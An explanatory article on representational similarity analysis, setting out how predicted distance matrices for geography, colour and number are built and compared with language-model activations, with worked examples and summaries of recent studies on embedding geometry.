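# Predicted distances for geography, colour and number, and how well neural network representations match them

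## What is a target matrix, and how is it compared with a model's activations?

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. All the activations at one layer have the same length, so we can treat them as points in a space with that many dimensions and measure the distance between any two. Many researchers who study language and vision models test whether these distances follow distances in the world. For example, they test whether the activation for Paris is closer to the one for Lyon than to the one for Tokyo, or whether the activations for 1, 2, 3 and so on fall along something like a number line.

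To test this, a researcher has to specify beforehand how far apart the items should be, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice. The distance between two cities could be the shortest path over the globe, the straight line on a flat map, or the travel time. Colour distances could be calculated in RGB, the red, green and blue values that drive a screen, or in CIELAB, a standard colour space from 1976 intended to make equal distances look equally different to people. Numbers can be placed on a linear scale or on a logarithmic one, where 1 is as far from 2 as 10 is from 20. Each choice produces a table of predicted distances between all pairs of items, called the target matrix. The distances between the network's activations for the same items form a second table, the activation matrix. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two tables, usually by correlating their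 entries.

The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain scans with computer models of vision, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which point in a scan. Tables of distances can be compared without knowing this, because their rows and columns stand for items, not units. The same method works for a language model, where an activation may hold thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "latitude". It builds on an older idea from psychology that the relations among mental representations may mirror the relations among the things they represent, whatever each representation looks like by itself. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, trace this idea back to around 1970.

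### From an item to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector for every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The word "seven" in a sentence therefore has 32 different vectors, and nearly all of the text before it can affect them. RSA requires one vector per item, so researchers have to choose a sentence, a token and a layer.

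In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) placed each number in four short carrier sentences, such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", and averaged the four resulting vectors at each layer. Averaging reduces the sentence's influence on the vector relative to the number's. Tokenization is a separate problem, because Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models split 10 into two tokens, while Llama 3 uses one. A researcher can average the vectors for the pieces or use only the last one, but if the model splits numbers into digits, the last piece of both 10 and 20 is 0.

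The choice of prompt and layer can affect how well a model's activations match the target matrix. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 5,000 English nouns. It compared the similarities between activations with similarities derived from the models' own choices in a task where each model saw a word with 16 candidates and picked the two most related. The mean correlation was 0.35 when each noun's vector was averaged over 50 natural sentences, and 0.46 when the vector came from the prompt of the word-choice task. The best layer was about 30% of the way through the network with prompts that focused on the word, and about 72% with the averaged sentences. A study that reports only one prompt and one layer may therefore miss a closer match elsewhere in the model.

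The next step is to choose how to measure the distance between two vectors x and y. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)². Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), so it depends only on their directions. Correlation distance, also common, is the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

If all the vectors have the same length, Euclidean and cosine distance put the pairs of items in the same order. Otherwise, the two orders can differ greatly. For example, if a network stores a number purely as length along one direction u, the activations for 1, 2, 10 and 20 are u, 2u, 10u and 20u. The Euclidean distances then reproduce the number line exactly, but the cosine distances are all zero because the vectors point in the same direction.

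In real language models, activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so the angles between them are all small and mostly reflect what the items share. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the mean vector over all items before computing cosines. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it doesn't fix the cosine distances in the toy network. The mean there is 8.25u, so the centred activations are −7.25u, −6.25u, 1.75u and 11.75u. The cosine distance is then 0 between 1 and 2, 0 between 10 and 20, and 2 for every other pair, which makes a perfect number line look like two clusters. It seems wise to report both Euclidean and cosine distances, as Cacioli did. The main comparison between target matrices in that study came out the same with either distance.

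### The target matrix for 1, 2, 10 and 20

Strictly speaking, a distance is a metric. It is zero between an item and itself and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). For positive numbers, the linear distance |a − b| and the logarithmic distance |log a − log b| are both metrics. Cosine distance is not, because it breaks the detour rule. Two vectors at a right angle are 1 apart, but the detour through the vector halfway between them is only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. RSA can still use tables of cosine distances, and van den Bosch and colleagues use the looser word "dissimilarity" to include measures that aren't metrics.

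For the numbers 1, 2, 10 and 20, each target matrix has four rows and four columns. In the linear matrix, the row for 2 holds its distances from the four numbers, which are 1, 0, 8 and 18. In the logarithmic matrix (natural logarithms; another base would only rescale it), the same row holds 0.69, 0, 1.61 and 2.30. The diagonal is all zeros and the lower half mirrors the upper half, so the six entries above the diagonal contain all the information. For n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 such entries.

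| Pair | Linear distance | Rank | Logarithmic distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.61 | 3 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 3 | 2.30 | 4.5 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 20 | 18 | 5 | 2.30 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 20 | 19 | 6 | 3.00 | 6 |

The pair 10 and 20 moves most in the ranking of distances. On the linear line, 10 and 20 are farther apart than 1 and 10. On the logarithmic line, they tie with 1 and 2 as the closest pair, because 20 is twice 10 and 2 is twice 1.

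### Correlating two matrices

The Pearson correlation between two columns of distances measures how well a straight line relates them. Multiplying every distance in a column by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change the correlation, but changing the relative spacing between the values can. For the two columns above, the correlation is 0.78.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on the ranks, with tied entries sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. It depends only on the order of the distances, not on how much they differ, and here it is 0.71. Kendall's correlation also uses only the order, but it compares the distances two at a time. Six distances form 15 pairs, of which 11 have the same order in the linear and logarithmic matrices, 2 have opposite orders, and the other 2 are tied in the logarithmic matrix. Subtracting the number of pairs with opposite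 orders from the number with the same order, then dividing by the total, gives (11 − 2)/15 = 0.60.

Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that the usual Spearman formula, and the version of Kendall's that leaves tied comparisons out of its denominator (0.64 here), are biased towards target matrices with many ties. They recommend a variant of Spearman's called ρₐ, the average score from breaking the ties at random, which is 0.69 for the four numbers. The difference is small here, but a target that records only whether two cities are on the same continent consists almost entirely of ties.

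Most studies of language models use Spearman. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the standard recipe a correlation distance between activations, followed by Spearman's correlation over the entries above the diagonal. The choice is defensible if a hypothesis predicts only which pairs are farther apart than others. It cannot establish an isometry, a match that preserves all distances up to one overall scale, since that is a claim about sizes. (Nor are the entries independent data points, as every distance from 10 involves the same activation for 10, and significance tests have to allow for that.)

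### Transforming distances and transforming coordinates

Rank correlation compares only the order of the distances. Replacing every entry in the linear matrix with its square root, √|a − b|, shrinks the six distances to values between 1 and 4.36 but keeps their order, so the Spearman correlation with the original matrix is exactly 1. Any strictly increasing function of the distances gives the same result. A researcher who uses rank correlation therefore cannot tell whether the network's distances grow in proportion to |a − b|, grow as its square root, or level off for far-apart items.

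Taking the square root of the numbers before measuring distances, |√a − √b|, changes the order of the distances. The distance between 10 and 20 becomes 1.31, less than the 1.75 between 2 and 10, whereas the linear distances are 10 and 8. The Spearman correlation with the linear matrix falls to 0.83. The logarithmic number line also transforms the numbers before measuring distances, so rank correlation can distinguish it from the linear line. Rank correlation could not distinguish log(1 + |a − b|) from the linear line for any set of numbers, because taking the logarithm after measuring distances preserves their order.

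The square-root line also shows that the best-fitting target a researcher tests can be wrong. Suppose a network spaced these four numbers by their square roots, and a researcher tested only the linear and logarithmic targets. The logarithmic target would have the higher Spearman correlation with the network's distances, 0.97 compared with 0.83, even though the network had not computed a logarithm.

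### Why a linear probe can succeed where the distances do not match

Much of the evidence on what networks represent comes from linear probes rather than RSA. A linear probe is a regression that predicts known coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, from an activation h as Wh + b. The researcher fits the weights W and the constant b on some items and checks the predictions on others. The fitted weights can stretch a dimension along which the activations barely vary, rotate the whole space, and discard any dimension that does not help the prediction, so an accurate probe does not prove that the network contains a map with the right distances.

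The extreme case is a network that gives each of the four numbers its own dimension, with activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Every pair is then √2 apart, so the distances don't reflect the numbers' order or spacing. Yet a probe with weights 1, 2, 10 and 20 returns the numbers perfectly, and one with weights 0, 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00 returns their logarithms. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this. If the activations of n items span n dimensions, any score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps is the same for all such representations. This condition is usually met with 4,096 dimensions and a few dozen numbers or colours. Testing on held-out items reveals the problem, because weights fitted to 1, 2 and 10 don't help to predict 20.

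But even when a probe genuinely passes the held-out test, the distances may not match. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It reported both correctly on new inputs, using a linear rule for each on its last hidden layer. In that layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. Squared Euclidean distances add up across perpendicular dimensions, so the easy feature also contributes about ten times as much to the average squared distance. In RSA, the network appeared very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. The underlying study, *Learned feature representations are biased by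 complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also found that two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd appear less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only simple linear features.

Repeating a quantity across units has a similar effect. If nine units of a network carry the same quantity, it counts three times as much in Euclidean distance as it would with one unit, but a probe can do equally well in both cases. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that two networks built on the same axes can have arbitrarily different distance tables if they repeat those axes a different number of times.

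A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that a linear decoder reveals a single projection of the geometry, whereas the distance matrix summarises the whole. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a response sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from it, and specific to the feature if little else makes the response vary. An accurate probe demonstrates sensitivity, but a close match of distances usually requires a good deal of specificity as well.

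Probes are therefore poor at distinguishing between rival distances. The same activations can support an accurate probe for a and another for log a, and the geometry under an accurate probe may be strongly curved. For example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, recovered the year linearly from word vectors whose components rise and fall like waves. An exact match with straight-line distances guarantees that a linear probe can recover the coordinates, but a probe can also succeed without such a match.

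Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the study of neural networks, is closely related to RSA. It compares two tables of inner products between mean-centred vectors, rather than tables of distances, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same factor changes neither the CKA nor the RSA score, but stretching a single dimension can change both.

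## Which distances should a model trained on text be expected to reproduce?

Maps and colour charts are not part of the input to a model trained only on text, so a researcher who proposes a target matrix needs a reason to expect the distances between the model's activations to match it. The reason can come from the physical world that the text describes, the perception of the people who wrote it, the statistics of the text, or the task in the prompt. These sources often lead to different predicted distances.

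| Source of the expectation | Cities | Colours | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Great-circle distance or travel time | Differences in the light itself | Linear number line |
| Human perception | Distances as people judge them | CIELAB | Logarithmic number line |
| Text statistics | Any distance that governs which names appear together | The same, for colour words | The same, for numerals |
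| Task in the prompt | The distance that the answer depends on | The same | The same |

The argument from the physical world is that knowing real distances helps to predict text. To continue "the flight from Paris to Tokyo took" with a sensible number of hours, a model needs some information about where the cities are. But as the linear-probe examples showed, activations can hold this information without being spaced like the cities. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that a probe can recover the cities' locations accurately than that distances between activations will match distances between cities. It also gives no reason to expect distances in kilometres rather than in hours of travel.

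The argument from perception is that people wrote the training text, so a model should reproduce the distances they perceive. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) draws on the idea of a conceptual space, in which the distance between two concepts encodes their similarity and guides what people infer. It cites evidence that people who get the day of the week wrong mostly name a neighbouring day. Perception favours CIELAB for colours and a compressed line for numbers. Arguments from efficient coding also favour a compressed line for numbers.

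A text-only model can learn about the world and human perception only through text. If people see teal and turquoise as similar but write about them in quite different contexts, the model has little evidence that they are similar. We should therefore expect its activations to reflect a physical or perceptual distance to the extent that the distance affects which words people write together.

The task separately affects distances, because a prompt can require a distance that the training text wouldn't lead us to expect. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes two cases from earlier work. In three mid-sized language models, whole numbers lie on a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which the models use for addition. Numbers with the same last digit coincide on the three shorter cycles, so 10 and 20 are close in a way that neither number line predicts. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5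 Haiku, the number of characters so far in a line of text lies on a curve, which the model twists to estimate the distance to the end of the line. A prompt can also supply the distances. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt was a random walk over a grid of words, and the model's activations took on the shape of the grid.

### From co-occurrence to waves

Karkada and colleagues worked out mathematically what the text-statistics argument predicts. Their theory is about word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model, of which word2vec is the best known. These models store one fixed vector per word and learn it entirely from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other.

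The first step is to correct the counts for how common each word is. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear in the same stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The corrected co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

It is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It stays between −2 and 2, and for moderate values it is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association.

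The central assumption is that, within a family of words such as the months, M depends only on distance, so Mᵢⱼ = C(dᵢⱼ) for some function C, called the kernel. January and February should then have the same co-occurrence as November and December, since both pairs are one month apart.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training word2vec approximately factorises M, producing vectors whose inner products wᵢ·wⱼ match the entries Mᵢⱼ with the smallest total squared error. An exact match is usually impossible with fewer dimensions than words, and the closest match keeps only the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which measures how much of M the pattern accounts for.

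For the months, these patterns must be waves, because moving every month along by one leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. By a standard result, the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. The embedding of month m therefore has the components a₁cos(2πm/12) and a₁sin(2πm/12), then a₂cos(4πm/12) and a₂sin(4πm/12), and so on. The first pair puts the months on a circle. The second pair goes round twice a year, and adding one of its components to the circle gives the saddle shape researchers have nicknamed a Pringle.

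The kernel determines the amplitudes. In the Wikipedia counts that the researchers used, C was close to an exponential, exp(−d/σ), where σ is the separation at which co-occurrence has dropped to 37% of its value at zero. If we rescale the year to have length 2, the wave with n cycles has wavenumber kₙ = πn and amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)).

Slow waves are therefore the largest. When σ is half a year, the second wave has about 27% of the variance of the first, and the third has about 12%. A range with two ends, such as the years of history, also gives waves of increasing frequency, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles.

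### The predicted distance levels off

The theory also predicts the distances between embeddings, and we can get them without adding up any waves. For any two vectors, the squared distance is the sum of their inner products with themselves minus twice their inner product with each other. (*Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) uses the same identity in a general theory of data with hidden positions.) If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the kernel exactly, this gives

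‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = C(0) + C(0) − 2C(d) = 2(1 − exp(−d/σ)).

| d/σ | Squared embedding distance | Embedding distance | Share of the maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 97% |

The squared embedding distance cannot exceed 2, so the embedding distance cannot exceed about 1.41. From the top row to the bottom row, the true distance grows thirtyfold, but the embedding distance only about triples. All pairs more than 3σ apart have embedding distances in the top 3% of the range.

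A rank correlation would not detect this levelling off, since the predicted distance still increases with d. But noise would disturb the order of the far pairs first, because their predicted distances are nearly equal. So the score for a set of cities on several continents could be low even if the match within each continent is good.

The theory does not specify what the distance d measures. A kernel could fall off with kilometres, hours of travel or differences in log a, and the derivation would be the same. In *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021) give two examples from outside language of how much the recovered distances depend on the statistic. They factorised the correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities and recovered positions that rose steadily with latitude but had no such relation to longitude. Flights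 between the world's roughly 10,000 airports carried more information about east and west. When they factorised a table of which airports had flights between them and measured distances along the resulting surface, New York and Los Angeles came out at opposite ends of the United States.

### Months, years and US states

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in the November 2023 English Wikipedia, which had 2.72 billion words after cleaning. They kept the 25,000 most common words and counted two words as co-occurring if they were within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. The exponential kernel closely fitted the counts for different months, and the months' embeddings formed a circle in calendar order. They had to leave May out when computing the plot's axes because "may" is also a verb.

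They then compared these embeddings with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The activations formed the same circle when the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by a month. When the prompt was only the month's name, May was out of place at every layer.

The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, and its components followed the predicted waves. The curve had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that how often they appear together does not depend only on the interval between them. Gemma's activations also had a pattern unrelated to time. Those for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar to one another because the model splits years into digits.

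For geography, they used the 48 contiguous US states and assumed a flat-map distance between the states' centres,

d = √((difference in latitude)² + 0.78 (difference in longitude)²),

with both differences in degrees. The factor 0.78 is there because a degree of longitude is shorter than a degree of latitude in the United States. At 39° north it is about 0.78 times as long, but the formula applies the factor to the squared difference, so it treats a degree of longitude as 0.88 of a degree of latitude and stretches the map somewhat from east to west. They set σ to 20 by eye and report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on it. California and New York are then about 2σ apart, which already puts their squared embedding distance at 86% of the maximum.

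The predicted components vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers first dropped the largest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. These results are good evidence that nearby states have similar activations, but much weaker evidence for the flat-map distance in particular, because the researchers compared maps of the components and did not test any other distance.

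### Deleting the co-occurrences between months

Word embeddings can capture the order of the months without data on how often two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. They then factorised the altered table for all 25,000 words, using 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their embeddings closely matched the deleted co-occurrences.

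The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. If every seasonal word is most common at one time of year and becomes less common further from it, then how often any two of them appear together depends only on the gap between their peak times. Thousands of such words produce a few very large eigenvalues, and changing 144 entries barely affects the corresponding eigenvectors. With as many dimensions as words, the embeddings could fit the zeros, but with only 1,000 they have to fit the broad patterns first.

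A further test supports this explanation. The researchers factorised a small table with only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

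The theory predicts that two cities' embeddings depend not only on how often the cities share a sentence but also on the words associated with each city, such as dialect words and the names of its rivers, foods and politicians. A target matrix should therefore use the distance that organises this wider vocabulary.

### Where the text follows the world, and where context intervenes

For the night sky, a model's activations do follow a real distance. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory of Karkada and colleagues to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, the components of the embedding are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere's surface. The three that vary most slowly give each point's position in three-dimensional space,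 and faster-varying ones follow in groups of five, seven and so on.

They tested this on activations that other researchers had collected for 188 stars and constellations, using prompts about closeness in the sky. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the angle between two objects, sorted into 10-degree bins, accounted for 49% of the variation in the inner products of their activations. After they shuffled the objects' labels, it accounted for 0.2%. The predicted ordering of the harmonics appeared in five of the seven models.

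The text behind this pattern must be fairly specialised. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of these names correlated at only 0.01 with the cosine of the angle between the objects, because most uses of the names had nothing to do with the sky. In four astronomy books totalling 131,000 words, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45. Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 books because they passed a test on this same correlation, so selection probably inflates the figures. The angle also measures distance only as seen from Earth, and two stars that almost touch in the sky can be hundreds of light years apart. So the activations match the distance people use to organise star guides, which is physical only in a limited sense.

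Storan and colleagues also repeated the test for months on the Wikipedia sample, and found that the interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance therefore seems a good approximation for months, even in a fairly small corpus, but it would need to be checked against counts for other word families.

Unlike word embeddings, a language model's activations depend on context, because attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages how much each token attends to each other token over a corpus, and uses these averages to predict the mean vector of each token at every layer. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, this worked better than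 a similar prediction from co-occurrence. Average attention and co-occurrence were strongly correlated, which may be why co-occurrence explains so much in real models.

In three sizes of the Pythia model, replacing all attention with its average did not harm predictions early in training, but it did later. So co-occurrence is a reasonable basis for predicting activations averaged over many sentences, but a less reliable one for a single prompt.

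### A feature as a metric space

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start with a distance and work out what activations consistent with it would look like. They define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. Examples are the years of the twentieth century, with the distance |x − y|, and the set of hues, with the shorter way round the colour wheel as the distance.

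The predicted distances rest on two assumptions. The first is that each value of the feature corresponds to one direction in activation space, that nearby values have nearby directions, and that no two values share a direction. A line of values then becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, but this assumption doesn't determine the spacing along them. The second is that, for values that are close together, the cosine similarity between their directions is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a function that has a continuous second derivative and decreases at zero.

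From these assumptions they prove a theorem about path lengths. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so for small d

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = 2(1 − g(d²)) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

where φ(x) is the direction for value x and g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. A small step of length d in the feature therefore moves the activation by √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem: the length of any path through the activations is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the feature.

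Measuring along the curve therefore recovers the feature's own distances, up to one overall scale, even if we know nothing else about g. Straight-line distances between the same activations may be badly distorted, because the curve can bend through many dimensions. Whiteley and colleagues had proved a similar result for factorised tables. In their result for the sphere, path lengths along the embedding are proportional to great-circle distance if similarity depends smoothly on the angle between two places.

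### Their tests on years, dates and colours

To study how a model represents years, Modell and colleagues took activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into separate features, to isolate the part that encodes the years 1900 to 1999. To measure distance along the curve these vectors form, they linked each year's vector to its 10 nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links. Position along the curve matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

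However, the path lengths showed no regular linear relationship with |x − y|, and the distances between recent years were too large. The researchers then placed each year at log(2019 − year), counting back from the model's release, and the path lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with the new distances. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

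The result is clear evidence against evenly spaced years in this model, but weaker evidence for a logarithm. The researchers chose the new scale after seeing the first one fail, and tested it on the same data. Over these hundred years, log(2019 − year) has a correlation of 0.99 with √(2019 − year) and, ignoring the sign, 0.98 with the year itself. A correlation coefficient can hardly separate such similar scales, so the shape of the scatter plot is more informative.

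The stretching of recent years also conflicts with Karkada and colleagues' assumption, under which every decade should have the same length. The two studies used different models and extracted the vectors differently, and it isn't known which difference explains the conflict.

The other two tests used a text-embedding model from OpenAI that turns a whole phrase into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For the 365 dates, the researchers compared path lengths with distances around a circle, min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|), and found a correlation of 0.97. For dates far apart, the cosine similarity was not consistent with the circle. This is compatible with the theorem, because its assumption concerns only nearby values.

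For colours, they took names from a large online survey by the webcomic XKCD and put them into a sentence about the colour of an object. The vectors formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. They judged a match between the distances and the hue circle only weakly plausible. They had removed pale and greyish colours and some outliers, so the remaining colours differed mainly in hue, and the test could not show how the model places pink relative to red. It also did not compare the hue circle with RGB or CIELAB.

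Both tests on the text-embedding model worked only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to their first few principal components (the directions with the most variance). The remaining components often have visible structure, so the researchers doubt that they are noise and think it more likely that the model represents similarities a circle can't capture. Wrong nearest-neighbour links are also a problem, because a single one between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin many path lengths at once. Removing such links often takes manual work.

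### Path lengths and the model's answers

Wurgaft and colleagues measured path lengths in a setting where the distances come from the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations and, separately, the output probabilities over questions with the same answer. If the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have overlapping outputs. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages in each space and compared distances in the two spaces. The table shows how two kinds of activation distance correlate with path length in output space.

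| Task | Path length between activations | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this agreement comes from order alone, because a curve that passes through the ages in sequence gets longer with every year in both spaces, however uneven the steps. But when the researchers moved the model's activation along the curve from one day to another, the output passed through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that were not neighbours. The model's answers therefore depend on position along the curve, which is a reason to test path lengths as well as straight-line distances.

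### Squared distance at short range: d or d²?

The theories of Karkada and Modell and their colleagues both relate similarity to distance, but they disagree about items that are close together. For small d, the exponential kernel gives

2(1 − exp(−d/σ)) ≈ 2d/σ,

so the squared embedding distance is proportional to d. In the theory of Modell and colleagues it is proportional to d². The reason is the shape of the kernel at zero. An exponential has a sharp point there, whereas g(d²) has a rounded top. The exponential kernel breaks the smoothness assumption, and the theorem on path lengths doesn't apply to it.

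Under the exponential kernel, a path that stops at every item along the way gets longer when a researcher adds items between the same endpoints. For a stretch of length σ divided into equal steps, the total path length is 4.4 with ten steps and 14.1 with a hundred, and it keeps growing as the steps get smaller. With a rounded kernel, exp(−d²/σ²), the total is 1.41 in both cases.

Keeping only the top components removes the conflict. For items on a loop, the squared distance is a sum over waves, proportional to

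Σ aₙ²(1 − cos kₙd).

For small d, each term 1 − cos kₙd is approximately kₙ²d²/2, so any finite number of waves gives a squared distance proportional to d², with a coefficient proportional to Σ aₙ²kₙ². With the exponential kernel, aₙ²kₙ² approaches 2/σ as the frequency rises. Each additional wave then adds about the same amount to the coefficient, and the full sum is infinite. The kernel therefore has a sharp point only in the limit of infinitely many waves.

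The months show the effect on a small scale. For illustration, we set σ to half a year and compare the squared distance between months two apart with that between neighbouring months. The ratio would be 2 if squared distance were proportional to d and 4 if it were proportional to d².

| Waves kept | Squared distance at two months ÷ squared distance at one month |
|---|---|
| First only (2 dimensions) | 3.7 |
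| First two (4 dimensions) | 3.4 |
| All (11 dimensions) | 1.8 |

The same kernel can therefore appear to match either theory's predictions, depending on how many components a researcher keeps. Modell and colleagues reduced their text embeddings to a few components before measuring path lengths, so their success with dates is compatible with an exponential kernel in the text.

In real counts, Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential fitted the months everywhere except on the diagonal of the table, where each month is paired with itself and the distance is zero. Changing every diagonal entry by κ changes the squared distance between any two different months by 2κ. If κ is positive, even very close items keep a fixed gap between them, and if it is negative, they come out closer than the kernel predicts. The change is spread evenly over all the components, so keeping only the top few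 also removes most of it.

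## How far apart are two cities on a globe, on a flat map and by travel time?

Neither RSA nor the theory of Karkada and colleagues defines the distance between two places, so a researcher has to choose a measure. All the measures except travel time use the cities' latitudes φ (degrees north of the equator) and longitudes λ (degrees east of Greenwich, negative to the west). Five cities show how the measures differ: Tokyo (35.69, 139.69), Los Angeles (33.94, −118.41), New York (40.71, −74.01), London (51.51, −0.13) and Keflavík (63.99, −22.61), the town beside Iceland's main airport.

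The table lists the ten pairs in order of great-circle distance. The last row gives each column's Spearman correlation with that distance, computed from the unrounded values. The flight times are illustrative and follow a simple rule, given below with the other formulas.

| Pair | Great circle (km) | Chord (km) | Raw plane (°) | Corrected plane (km) | Mercator (°) | By air (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
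| London–Keflavík | 1,900 | 1,900 | 25.7 | 1,920 | 32.6 | 2.7 |
| Los Angeles–New York | 3,950 | 3,890 | 44.9 | 4,000 | 45.2 | 5.2 |
| New York–Keflavík | 4,170 | 4,090 | 56.4 | 4,350 | 64.7 | 5.4 |
| New York–London | 5,570 | 5,390 | 74.7 | 5,820 | 75.5 | 7.1 |
| Los Angeles–Keflavík | 6,930 | 6,590 | 100.4 | 7,750 | 107.1 | 12.6 |
| Los Angeles–London | 8,770 | 8,100 | 119.6 | 9,860 | 120.7 | 10.8 |
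| Tokyo–Los Angeles | 8,810 | 8,130 | 258.1 | 9,300 | 258.1 | 10.9 |
| Tokyo–Keflavík | 8,820 | 8,130 | 164.7 | 12,060 | 168.6 | 16.5 |
| Tokyo–London | 9,560 | 8,690 | 140.7 | 11,400 | 141.5 | 11.7 |
| Tokyo–New York | 10,850 | 9,580 | 213.8 | 12,800 | 213.8 | 13.3 |
| Spearman with great circle | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

### Over the globe and through it

The standard way to compute great-circle distance is the haversine formula. With Δφ and Δλ for the differences in latitude and longitude, and R = 6,371 km for the Earth's mean radius, it is

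a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R arcsin √a,

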